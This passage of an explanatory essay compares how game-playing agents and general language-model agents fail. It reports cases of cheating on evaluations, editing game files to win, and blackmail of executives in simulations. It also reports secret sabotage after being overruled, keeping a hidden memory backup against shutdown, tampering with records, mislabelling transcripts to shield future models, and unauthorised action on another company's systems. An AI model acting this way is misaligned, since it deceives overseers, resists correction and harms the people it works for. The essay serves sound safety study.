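Pausing is just another button press, so the program stayed within its search space, and nothing crashed. The mismatch was between the game people had in mind, in which pausing is not a move, and the game the program was searching. The result looks a little like Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man, because the program avoided "game over" without any instruction to survive. But it didn't keep its options open in any useful way, since a player that never resumes the game never uses them.

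Lehman and colleagues also describe a case in which something like an off switch did affect what a system learned. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve. To keep them from evolving to copy themselves faster, he tested each mutant separately and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. After a while the copying rate rose anyway, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying themselves during the test. They could not foresee deletion or want to avoid it. Those that happened to pass the test survived, and their descendants inherited the traits that had let them pass.

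These cases suggest that a leak has three requirements. At least one of the program's possible outputs must have an effect that the designers overlooked or did not count as part of the task. That effect must improve the program's score or its chance of surviving selection. And the search or training must try the output often enough to detect the improvement. Omohundro's robot would predict the advantage, but simulated evolution can find it by accident.

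AlphaZero has very few ways to affect anything outside the game. In chess, it can only choose from a fixed list of moves on a 64-square board, so it cannot pause the game or name a square far off the board. In self-play it controls both sides, so a move that crashed the program would stop the game for both players and produce no result to learn from.

A commenter in an online discussion of these arguments nevertheless suggested how a program like AlphaZero might learn to affect things outside its game. A tree search can use a great deal of memory, and when a computer runs out, its operating system may shut down other programs to free some. If the freed memory let the search look further ahead and win more often, training might reinforce whatever style of play used up the memory. The program would then have learned to shut down other programs without having any representation of them. This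 is possible in principle for some designs. In AlphaZero's training, however, the search always ran 800 simulations per move, so extra memory would not have let it search any further. Extra memory could have helped in the matches against Stockfish, where the limit was a minute per move, but by then the weights were fixed and the program could no longer learn.

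## How do game-playing agents fail?

Game-playing agents can also fail within the game itself. Designers may give an agent the wrong objective, or the agent may learn the wrong goal from a correct objective. Even programs that beat every human player have weaknesses, some of which lead to mistakes an amateur would not make.

### A boat that never finished the race

In the video game CoastRunners, boats race round a course. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the company included the game in an internal test of racing ability because it assumed the score would reflect how well an agent raced.

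The agent OpenAI trained found a lagoon with three targets that reappeared some time after a boat hit them. It learned to turn in a large circle and hit each target just as it reappeared. It kept catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way round the course, yet its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

This is specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designers did not intend. The agent had learned well, since it found a better way to collect points than racing, but OpenAI had rewarded the wrong thing.

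DeepMind (2020) explains the CoastRunners mistake in terms of reward shaping, which means giving an agent some rewards on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. OpenAI Five's rewards for kills and gold are another example. Shaping can change which behaviour is best unless it is "potential-based", meaning that designers assign every situation a number and reward the agent for the change in that number. If the number were the percentage of the course completed, a boat that went from 40% to 50% would gain 10 points and lose them again if it drifted back to 40%, so a full circle would earn nothing (ignoring discounting). In CoastRunners, the boat keeps its points for each target, so it gains points with every circle.

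Game-playing agents can fail when people want something that is hard to measure and reward something easier to measure instead. AlphaZero did not have this problem because it was rewarded for the result of the game, which was exactly what its designers cared about and is completely defined by the rules.

OpenAI suggested training agents to imitate people, most of whom would try to finish the race, or asking people to rate some of the agent's attempts. It also suggested letting an agent learn the usual goal of racing games from many other games, but admitted that this could go wrong too. If those games had a small penalty for leaving the road, the agent might learn that leaving the road never matters much.

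### Running past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) used a simple game called CoinRun to show that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. A program generated the levels, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a few routes, and it learned to reach the coin reliably.

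The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation even though its training objective was correct.

The forum post about chess programs argued that training cannot distinguish between goals that lead to the same results. In CoinRun, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, but researchers could test this argument by building levels where the two goals conflict. Going right was apparently easier to learn. "Go to the tall wall" would also have fitted the training, but further experiments gave more support to "go right".

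Langosco and colleagues separate goal misgeneralisation from incompetence using Orseau and colleagues' distinction between agents and devices. They count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the reward is low and the behaviour is more probable for a system pursuing some goal than for one pursuing none. They think such failures may be more dangerous than the accidents an incompetent agent can cause, because a competent agent with the wrong goal can use all its skill to bring about something very bad.

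More varied training greatly reduced the failures in CoinRun, even when the coin was placed at random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent could learn to collect coins anywhere in a level if the training coins were spread over the rightmost fifth. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent using a different learning method found the right goal without any information about rewards in the new levels, although it kept learning in them.

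Once designers notice that the coin is always at the end, they can easily vary its position during training. In a more complicated environment, many features occur together during training, and designers may not know which ones to vary separately.

Agents can also come to pursue something that was useful only as a means. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent earned rewards for opening chests and needed a key for each one. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so every key was worth picking up. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. The language model in the maze behaved similarly, sometimes going out of its way for a key it didn't need, though nobody has shown that the cause was the same.

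### A weak player that beats KataGo

KataGo is a Go program that learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did, and is far stronger than any human. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary, an opponent whose only purpose was to beat KataGo.

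The researchers adapted AlphaZero's training method. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of against itself, and it learned only from its own moves. During its tree search, it ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run this network on any position but did not use its weights. An untrained adversary would have lost every game against KataGo at full strength, so they started it against an early version and moved it on to stronger ones as it improved. Later they also let KataGo search more before each move.

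The first adversary exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead on points, and it won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that played without search. After the researchers prevented KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games against it, so they trained another.

Training the new adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, which the researchers estimate is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. Even with ten million simulations per move, which take more than an hour on a powerful home computer, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

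The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of connected stones, which the adversary then surrounds and captures. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring.

This helps to explain why more search is only a partial defence. AlphaZero's search averages the network's values, which cancels out errors only when the network overrates some positions and underrates others. If the network misjudges every position with a threatened ring in the same way, the average will be wrong too, unless the search reaches the capture.

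People can use the method without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who co-wrote the paper, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own games on a public Go server against a highly ranked KataGo program run by other people. He even won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost never leave a human professional losing. Other players have since beaten several other top Go programs in the same way.

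### Why the defences failed

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the improved KataGo, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games at 4,096 simulations per move.

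In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat that adversary. In the other, they replaced KataGo's neural network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They trained new adversaries against each defended program.

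| Defended program | New attack | Simulations per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | A new ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | The same | 65,536 | 27% |
| The same | KataGo gives away two stones and cannot safely recapture | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo with more such training, May 2024 | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | The last adversary from those rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
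| The same | An adversary that had not taken part | 512 | 81% |
| The same | The same | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | A retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

(The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a shorter account of the same experiments.) The defences helped somewhat. After the nine rounds, for example, the outside adversary almost never won once KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. But each defended program still lost a large share of games to at least one opponent, and most of the attacks were variations on the ring. KataGo seems to have to learn each variation separately, though a human finds them all about equally easy to deal with.

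The vision transformer's losses suggest that the type of network is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that plays only against copies of itself never faces an opponent that understands rings better than it does, so its games never reveal the mistake.

In the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work, and they also suggest methods that train a population of different players. They expect more open-ended systems to be harder to defend than Go programs, which are very strong and face attackers who can only make legal moves. Wang and colleagues, however, accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The ring may be peculiar to Go, and these experiments do not show how common such weaknesses are elsewhere.

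*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists adversarial attacks among the known imperfections of programs like AlphaZero. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) looked for weaknesses in a different way, by using AlphaZero's method to train agents on two games small enough for another program to calculate the best moves exactly.

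The two games were Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a grid, along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever takes the top left corner loses. The researchers checked 60 self-play games of Connect Four and 60 on each of two rectangular Chomp boards, and found at least one mistake in every game. The agents chose a best move 78.5% of the time in Connect Four, but only 47.4% of the time on a 10 by 11 Chomp board. However, the example games on square Chomp boards were perfect.

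Some of the Connect Four mistakes may be harmless, because the exact solver ranks a quick win above a slow one and AlphaZero's objective does not. But Kong and colleagues report that the agents also turned winning positions into drawn or lost ones. When the researchers added the solver's best moves to the training, the agents played all 60 games on the 10 by 11 board perfectly but still made mistakes in every game of Connect Four.

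### Different answers to the same position

Chess has no exact solver, so a chess program's mistakes are harder to find. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) finds them by checking whether a program's answers are consistent. If a program gives different values to two positions that must have the same value, at least one of its answers is wrong, even if no human can tell which.

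They applied four checks to Leela Chess Zero, running 400 simulations for each evaluation. One check swapped the two players' pieces and whose turn it was. Another rotated or reflected positions without pawns or castling, which doesn't affect the game because only pawn moves and castling depend on direction. A third compared Leela's evaluations before and after a player's only legal move. The last did the same for the move Leela recommended, since the best move should leave the expected result roughly unchanged.

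Fluri and colleagues tested whether the chess engine Leela evaluates equivalent positions consistently, and it usually did. On Leela's scale from −1 to +1, swapping the players changed the value by more than 0.05 in only 0.4% of 400,000 positions. Rotating or reflecting the board caused changes of that size in about a fifth of 200,000 positions, and changes of more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or roughly 180 positions. In the worst examples shown, rotating or reflecting the board changed a player's estimated winning chances by up to 69%. In a position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black and estimated Black's winning chances at 68%. After the move, its estimate fell to zero because the move let White force checkmate.

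Eight times as much search cut the number of failures by a factor of three to about seven. Deliberately looking for bad positions, instead of picking them at random, found up to nine times more large failures. Stockfish, which uses a different kind of search, also failed some checks of every type.

In these failures, Leela's objective stays the same when the board is turned round, but its forecast is wrong in at least one of the two positions. The consistency checks can't find every weakness, because a program that misjudged all threatened rings in the same way would still pass.

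### When the moves are physical

All these failures result only in lost points or games because the programs control only games. But people can train a narrow agent in a simulation and then connect it to something else.

In August 2020, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest between programs that flew simulated F-16 fighter jets in close combat. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), eight teams had spent less than a year developing and training the programs. The Center for Public Integrity reports that DARPA's acting deputy director said in a speech opening the contest that the agency's tools were ready for weapons-system designers to use. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. Fortune (2020) reported that the simulated guns were in effect laser beams,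 and that the officer in charge said the result came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers".

In December 2022, developers loaded air-combat software into the X-62A, a modified F-16, less than three years after the software first flew simulated jets (DARPA, *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*, 2023). The X-62A then flew practice dogfights against F-16s with human pilots, and the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour (Kohler, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, 2024). Safety pilots on board could disconnect the AI but never had to during the dogfights. The team had programmed safety rules for the AI, and DARPA said the AI never broke the norms human pilots follow for safe flight (Breaking Defense, 2024).

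Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) describes a missile-evading agent that trained on billions of simulated missions in hours. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) reports that the agent later evaded a simulated missile while flying the real X-62A. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (August 2026) announced that an AI agent had used a real targeting sensor to intercept a live target 27 times over eight flights.

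An agent that can only evade missiles is about as narrow as a chess program, but a bad decision could destroy an aircraft and kill people. The failures in games all have plausible counterparts in missile evasion. A simulator might reward the wrong thing, or real missions might lack some feature of the simulated ones, just as CoinRun's test levels no longer had the coin in its usual place. The Air Force Research Laboratory quotes an official who calls live flights critical for checking how the real world differs from the simulator. An enemy would also have a strong motive to look for a weakness like the one KataGo has with ring-shaped groups of stones.

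A few successful flights provide little evidence about rare failures. Even if all 27 intercepts succeeded, an agent that fails one time in 20 would match that record about a quarter of the time (0.95^27 ≈ 0.25).

### The risk profile of narrow agents

Narrow agents can fail because their objective is wrong, because they learned the wrong goal even though the objective was right, or because they misjudge situations their training did not prepare them for. Language-model agents can fail in these ways too. Narrow agents can go wrong in fewer ways because they can take fewer kinds of action, but even very skilled ones can fail. For example, Wang and colleagues beat KataGo when it was already far better at Go than any human.

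How much harm an agent can do depends mainly on what its outputs control. The kind of mistaken evaluation that makes KataGo lose a game could kill people if it occurred in a system flying an aircraft. Wang and colleagues give financial trading and self-driving vehicles as other examples where failures like KataGo's could be disastrous. A narrow agent is unlikely to extend its own reach, since its training doesn't reward that unless its moves can affect something outside the game, as they did for the program that crashed its opponents. People can extend its reach simply by connecting it to new equipment.

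Some failures, like the boat going in circles, are obvious to anyone watching, but others don't show until conditions change. The CoinRun agent looked perfect until someone moved the coin, and people had used KataGo for about three years before Wang and colleagues published its weakness. KataGo's own confidence didn't reveal the problem. But testing is much easier in a bounded domain, where researchers can play thousands of games, compare the agent's moves with an exact solver's, or train an adversary, all without putting anyone in danger.

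Stopping a narrow agent is usually easy, since it has no way to resist, but someone may have to act quickly. There is no rush to switch off a chess program. But if the 1,200 miles per hour in the dogfights was the two aircraft's closing speed, a safety pilot had just over a second to act when they were 2,000 feet apart. Repairing an agent can take much longer than stopping it. Wu began training KataGo against the ring attack in December 2022, and a new version of the attack still won more than half of its games against the May 2024 network.

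## How do general long-horizon agents fail?

KataGo and the CoinRun agent failed by making ordinary moves in a game. A language model that plays a game through a computer may also be able to change the program that runs the game, which gives it another way to fail.

### An unwinnable game

In *Winning at All Cost*, Malmqvist (2025) gave three language models, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek's r1, a game of tic-tac-toe that they could not win. Each player had three marks on the board, and it was the model's turn. The opponent held the centre and both top corners, so it could complete either diagonal on its next move. The model could block only one of them and had no winning move.

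Malmqvist gave the models a written description of a computer instead of access to a real one. The description included the files that stored the board, the rules and the opponent's program. It also listed the available actions, such as making a move, editing a file and ending the session. Each model replied once, stating what it would do. The table shows how often the models chose to edit a file under each of six instructions.

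| Instruction | o1 | o3-mini | r1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Aim to win | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Aim to win, as an "evil" player | 11% | 75% | 48% |
| Do anything to win | 28% | 62% | 36% |
| Always find a creative way to win | 63% | 80% | 81% |
| Never consider a move that leads to a loss | 3% | 0% | 0% |

With the last instruction, the models ended the session in 51% to 66% of their replies, which is one way to avoid losing. With no instruction, they always made a legal move, even though every legal move led to a loss.

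Averaged over all six instructions, o3-mini edited files 37.1% of the time, r1 27.5% and o1 17.5%. Malmqvist suggests that newer models built for reasoning may be more inclined to exploit loopholes. These results are weak evidence for a trend, because there were only three models and OpenAI had trained o1 to reason too. The averages also depend on which instructions were tested.

It is debatable whether editing a file counts as specification gaming when the instruction is to find a creative way to win a hopeless game, because some people would take that as a hint to cheat. Malmqvist had no human players for comparison, and acknowledges that the description of the files may have led the models to suggest editing them. The study is good evidence that these models could find a way round the rules and would propose it with a little encouragement, but much weaker evidence of what they would do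 on a real computer.

AlphaZero could not have done the same. A copy trained on tic-tac-toe would receive the board as input and choose one of the three empty squares. Its search would find that all three lose, and it would play one anyway unless its designers had set it to resign. It would have no information about the files, no way to edit them, and no way to receive an instruction to be creative.

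The language models also found the loophole much faster than earlier programs had. Simulated evolution tried many networks before producing the five-in-a-row player that crashed its opponents. The language models needed no trials because they already knew enough about files in general to work out what editing one would do.

### When cheating spoils the measurement

GPT-5.6 Sol, a more recent OpenAI model, had real tools when METR (2026) evaluated it on software tasks in June. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time.

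METR considers a model to be cheating when it improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts.

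| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given; outside the range METR considers reliable |

Counting the attempts as failures may underrate a model that could have done some of the tasks honestly, while counting them as successes credits the model for work it avoided. Discarding them left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the confidence interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing systems at software and research tasks.

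GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating is a more serious problem than the CoastRunners boat's circling because it interfered with a test of the model's capabilities, and people use such tests to decide what precautions a model needs.

METR nevertheless found the result somewhat reassuring. The model's misbehaviour was fairly overt, and OpenAI had detected and reported incidents of its own, so METR thought that OpenAI would probably also notice more worrying tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. It would be more concerned if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. This is a reasonable concern, but it means that a clean record would be hard to interpret. Some of the incidents OpenAI reported already involved attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says that it did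 not change its conclusions as a result.)

### Blackmail in a fictional company

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested what agents would do if they could achieve their goals only by causing harm. It put 16 models from several developers into simulated workplaces (Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*).

According to *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives*, each model had a mission, an immediate threat to it, and a chance to remove the threat by blackmailing a colleague. Every model did so at least some of the time. In the best-known version, the model read a company's emails, which showed that the company was about to replace it and that the person behind the decision was having an affair.

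Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, according to Nolan. The rate was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. In a more extreme scenario, the models could cancel an emergency alert that would have saved a fictional executive's life. Most of them took actions that led to the executive's death when they faced both replacement and a conflict between their goal and the executive's plans.

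Unlike AlphaZero, these agents had the information and means that the switch-off calculation requires. But the scenarios were contrived, as Anthropic's researchers emphasised. They called the emergency-alert one "extremely contrived". The researchers forced the models to choose between failure and harm, whereas a real agent could usually raise the problem with someone or find another solution.

The forum thread *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?* quotes Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers, on how the team built the blackmail scenario. They went through hundreds of prompts and kept adding details: the chief executive was unreachable, employees had already failed to change the decision, and the replacement was imminent. The 96% is therefore the failure rate in a scenario that researchers had refined until it produced failures, not an estimate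 of how often agents blackmail people in ordinary use.

However, Lynch was surprised that prompts developed on Claude also worked on every other leading model. If the scenario had depended on a peculiarity of Claude, it should have worked poorly on the others. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a post responding to the objection that such evaluations are contrived, also notes that the rates were similar across companies' models.

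Wang and colleagues' adversary demonstrated a weakness in KataGo, but that doesn't mean KataGo loses as often to ordinary players. Similarly, the blackmail scenarios demonstrate a weakness, and how much it matters depends on how often similar situations arise by accident and whether anyone would create them deliberately.

### Did the problem go away?

Newer models do much better on the same scenarios. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has committed blackmail in this evaluation. In a replication described in *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), models from several companies all refused to commit corporate espionage. In the blackmail scenario, they either refused or ran out of space while apparently moving towards a refusal. The paper calls for harder and less public scenarios, since good behaviour in a well-known test may not extend to unfamiliar ones.

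Models may also behave well because they recognise the test. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a passage from the system card Anthropic published for its model Haiku 4.5. In it, Anthropic says it left out the full results because the model had often said it was being tested, so the company did not trust its behaviour to represent what it would do in a real situation.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment in which researchers suppressed the internal activity by which Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents that it is being tested. The model's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. Recognising the test therefore seems to account for some of its good behaviour, but 7% is still far below Opus 4's 96%.

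Anthropic also compared ways of training the behaviour out. Training on examples in which a model behaved well in similar scenarios reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the model's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, produced the same improvement. These examples were quite unlike the test, so the improvement is less likely to come from familiarity with it.

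### Newer failures, simulated and real

Lynch and colleagues looked for other failures in more recent models. In one simulation, an agent at an AI company had objected to an experiment on ethical grounds and its team had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly changed the experiment in 11 of 20 runs and intervened openly, without permission, in another eight. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, secretly changed it in one run. The other ten models made no secret changes in 200 runs, though all of them sometimes intervened openly.

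Another simulation tested whether agents would help a user do something wrong. The founder of a failed company asked an agent to tidy up records that showed a suspicious $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. In some runs GPT-5.5 went to the opposite extreme and used the founder's laptop to warn people about him without his permission. Lynch and colleagues caution against using these numbers to rank models, because they developed each scenario by testing it on only a few models.

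Some failures have also happened outside simulations. Lynch and colleagues describe an autonomous agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used open-source library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting it.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation acted without authorisation on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seem to have acted mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

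### A goal, a habit or a faulty test?

Faulty tests explain part of this behaviour. METR cites an estimate that about 30% to 40% of the tasks in the July evaluation were impossible to complete as intended, and it thinks that these tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. Malmqvist's game was unwinnable, and the blackmail scenarios left the models no harmless way to succeed. But faulty tests do not explain why an agent would break the rules when it could report that the task was impossible. People also assign impossible tasks at work, usually by mistake, so a general agent needs to handle them safely.

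Training may also have rewarded bad habits. If a model earns reward whenever its work passes an automatic check, it may learn to do whatever passes the check, much as the CoastRunners boat learned to collect points. This would fit GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on software tasks and the July agents' attention to the scorer. It is a conjecture, because METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

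Anthropic considered whether its rewards had accidentally encouraged blackmail and decided that this was probably not the main cause. It attributes the behaviour mostly to the pre-trained model, meaning the model after it had learned from large amounts of text but before further training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations without tools, and this did not carry over well to agents. The CoinRun agent similarly went wrong in situations that its training levels had never included.

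Neither explanation requires the agent to care about a particular outcome. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the consequences of an action, leaving everything else the same, and seeing whether the agent's choice changes.

Lynch and colleagues did this with models acting as judges. Each judge read a transcript in which another model had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds. The judge then had to label that model "compliant" or "non-compliant", and the correct label was always "non-compliant". In one version, the researchers told the judge that transcripts labelled "non-compliant" would be used to discourage similar behaviour in future models. In another, they said the same about transcripts labelled "compliant".

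Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time in the first version and 3.3% of the time in the second. For Claude Mythos Preview, the rates were 85.6% and 16.7%. If the judges had simply been lenient towards refusals, their rates would have been similar in both versions, so their choices seem to have depended on how the labels would affect future models. Nobody had asked them to protect those models' behaviour. This is better evidence that an agent has its own aims than the useless key in the maze, and it is closer to the stronger kind of wanting that Christiano thought arguments for AI risk needed.

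The Claude models did not pursue this aim very persistently, though. When Lynch and colleagues defined the labels more strictly, Opus 4.8 chose the correct one 92.2% of the time, even when the label would be used to discourage refusals. When the judges were allowed to decline to answer, the Claude models mostly declined, although some still gave wrong labels. Judges from other companies made far fewer mistakes in the original test, but the researchers had chosen transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to treat as morally important.

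These explanations can all apply to the same failure. An impossible task may give an agent a reason to look for a loophole, training may have made it quick to do so, and the agent may then overcome one obstacle after another to reach it. By Soares's behavioural definition, that persistence counts as wanting something even if it began as a habit. But it does not show that the agent has one stable aim across situations. GPT-5.5 helped the founder in some runs and worked against him in others. Determining whether such failures are coherent or random requires separate evidence.

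### The two risk profiles side by side

The most serious risks of general agents are still projections. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish local harms from catastrophic and existential ones. Catastrophic harms affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow recovery, while existential harms are those from which humanity could never recover its full potential. One route to disaster they describe is a "treacherous turn", in which a system appears to share people's aims during training and reveals different ones once it is capable enough. They also expect risks to grow with capabilities, though their graph of this is an illustration rather than a forecast.

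| | Narrow agents: observed | General agents: observed | General agents: projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to fail | Wrong objectives, wrong goals learned from correct objectives, and misjudged situations | Cheating on tests and unauthorised action; in simulations, also blackmail, sabotage and help with fraud | A treacherous turn, or long-term plans to gain power |
| Reach of the harm | Lost games, with greater harm possible if people connect the agent to an aircraft or other equipment | A personal attack on a volunteer and unauthorised action on another company's systems | Up to permanent human loss of control |
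| Ease of noticing | Often obvious, but KataGo's weakness went unpublished for about three years | Some cheating is overt, but it can distort measurements, and some models recognise tests | Agents may learn to hide misbehaviour from monitoring |
| Ease of stopping | No resistance, though a fast-moving aircraft leaves little time | People can stop agents, but some harm may already be done; attempts to avoid shutdown have appeared in simulations | A capable agent might foresee a shutdown and prevent it |
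| Ease of repair | KataGo's defences helped, but new attacks still worked | Training removed blackmail from a known test, with less certain effects elsewhere | Nobody knows whether present methods will work on much more capable agents |

In one of the simulated attempts to avoid shutdown, Lynch and colleagues had instructed Gemini 3.1 Pro to comply gracefully if its operator shut it down. When the operator asked it to finish its work, it made a public backup of its memory files. When the operator told it to remove the backup, it did so but secretly kept another copy. This is a single transcript from a search for bad behaviour, and the agent could not have done much to stop a determined operator. Its behaviour is still much closer to that of Omohundro's chess robot than anything AlphaZero has done.

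For the projected risks to materialize, an agent with a tendency like this would also need to keep the same aim for a long time, plan around people trying to stop it, and have enough access to succeed. METR thinks limited capability does more than good alignment to prevent a catastrophic loss of control over current models, and expects alignment to matter more as capabilities improve. Anthropic likewise says its models are not yet capable enough for a tendency to blackmail to pose catastrophic risks.

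AlphaZero got better at chess without becoming harder to switch off, but a general agent that is safe because it lacks some ability may become unsafe when its developers add that ability.

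## Does mastery of games show that general coherent agency can be built?

The projected risks of general agents all involve a system that nobody has built yet, which would outperform people at most kinds of work and pursue the same goal for months or years. People who argue about whether such a system is possible often cite game-playing programs. A chess program resembles such a system in that it plays better than any human and pursues one goal throughout the game, but it plays on a board of 64 squares, under rules that its programmers gave it.

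### From a small game to a very large one

In the discussion of *Chess bots do not have goals*, the MIRI staff member used chess programs to answer people who say that AI will never outdo humans at thinking tasks or never pursue a goal robustly for a long time. The staff member then argued that if a machine can play a game with n variables better than any human, it seems plausible that machines could eventually, in principle, do the same in a game with 2n, 100n or 10^80 variables. The last number is a common estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe, so that game would in effect be the world.

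The forum poster doubted that any reasonable person says "never", and the staff member replied that people say it very often. One example refutes "never", but it doesn't show how hard the next case will be. The argument extends from n to 10^80 only if chess programs pursue one end in a way that could work elsewhere, and the world differs from chess mainly in size.

Chess programs pursue a single goal consistently, but their design makes this easy. AlphaZero starts a new search at every move with the same instruction to favour high values, so it doesn't need to remember its goal. A language-model agent has to work out what it is doing from a growing text and its own notes. Its designers could repeat the instruction after every step, as in Christiano's example of a system that someone keeps asking for the next action, but the agent would still have to judge which of today's actions will help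 with a result six months away, which is the hard part. AlphaZero learned to make such judgments about chess from millions of finished games, and KataGo's defeats at Go show that even that kind of practice can leave gaps.

Go provides a modest test of whether size is the main difference. Chess has fewer than 10^50 possible positions and Go has about 10^170. According to Plaat, Go programs were stuck at around strong amateur level for years. Monte Carlo tree search and neural networks got them past that level, although most of the field had considered neural networks too slow and inaccurate for games. This supports the staff member's "eventually, in principle", but also suggests that a larger game may need ideas nobody has had yet.

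The world also lacks four things that AlphaZero could rely on, though later game-playing systems managed without some of them. One, EfficientZero, a successor to MuZero, reached roughly human-level scores on 26 Atari games after the equivalent of two hours of play on each (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021, *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*).

| What AlphaZero had | Systems that managed without it | What those systems still needed |
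|---|---|---|
| Exact rules to search with | MuZero, which learned its own model; OpenAI Five, which did not search | A simulator that applied the rules during training |
| A complete view of the state | OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and CICERO | A great deal of practice, or a language model, to guess at what was hidden |
| Cheap replays | None completely, though EfficientZero needed far fewer | A game that restarts after every failure |
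| A certain verdict | SIMA 2 in part, when another model scored its attempts | A model that can recognise success |

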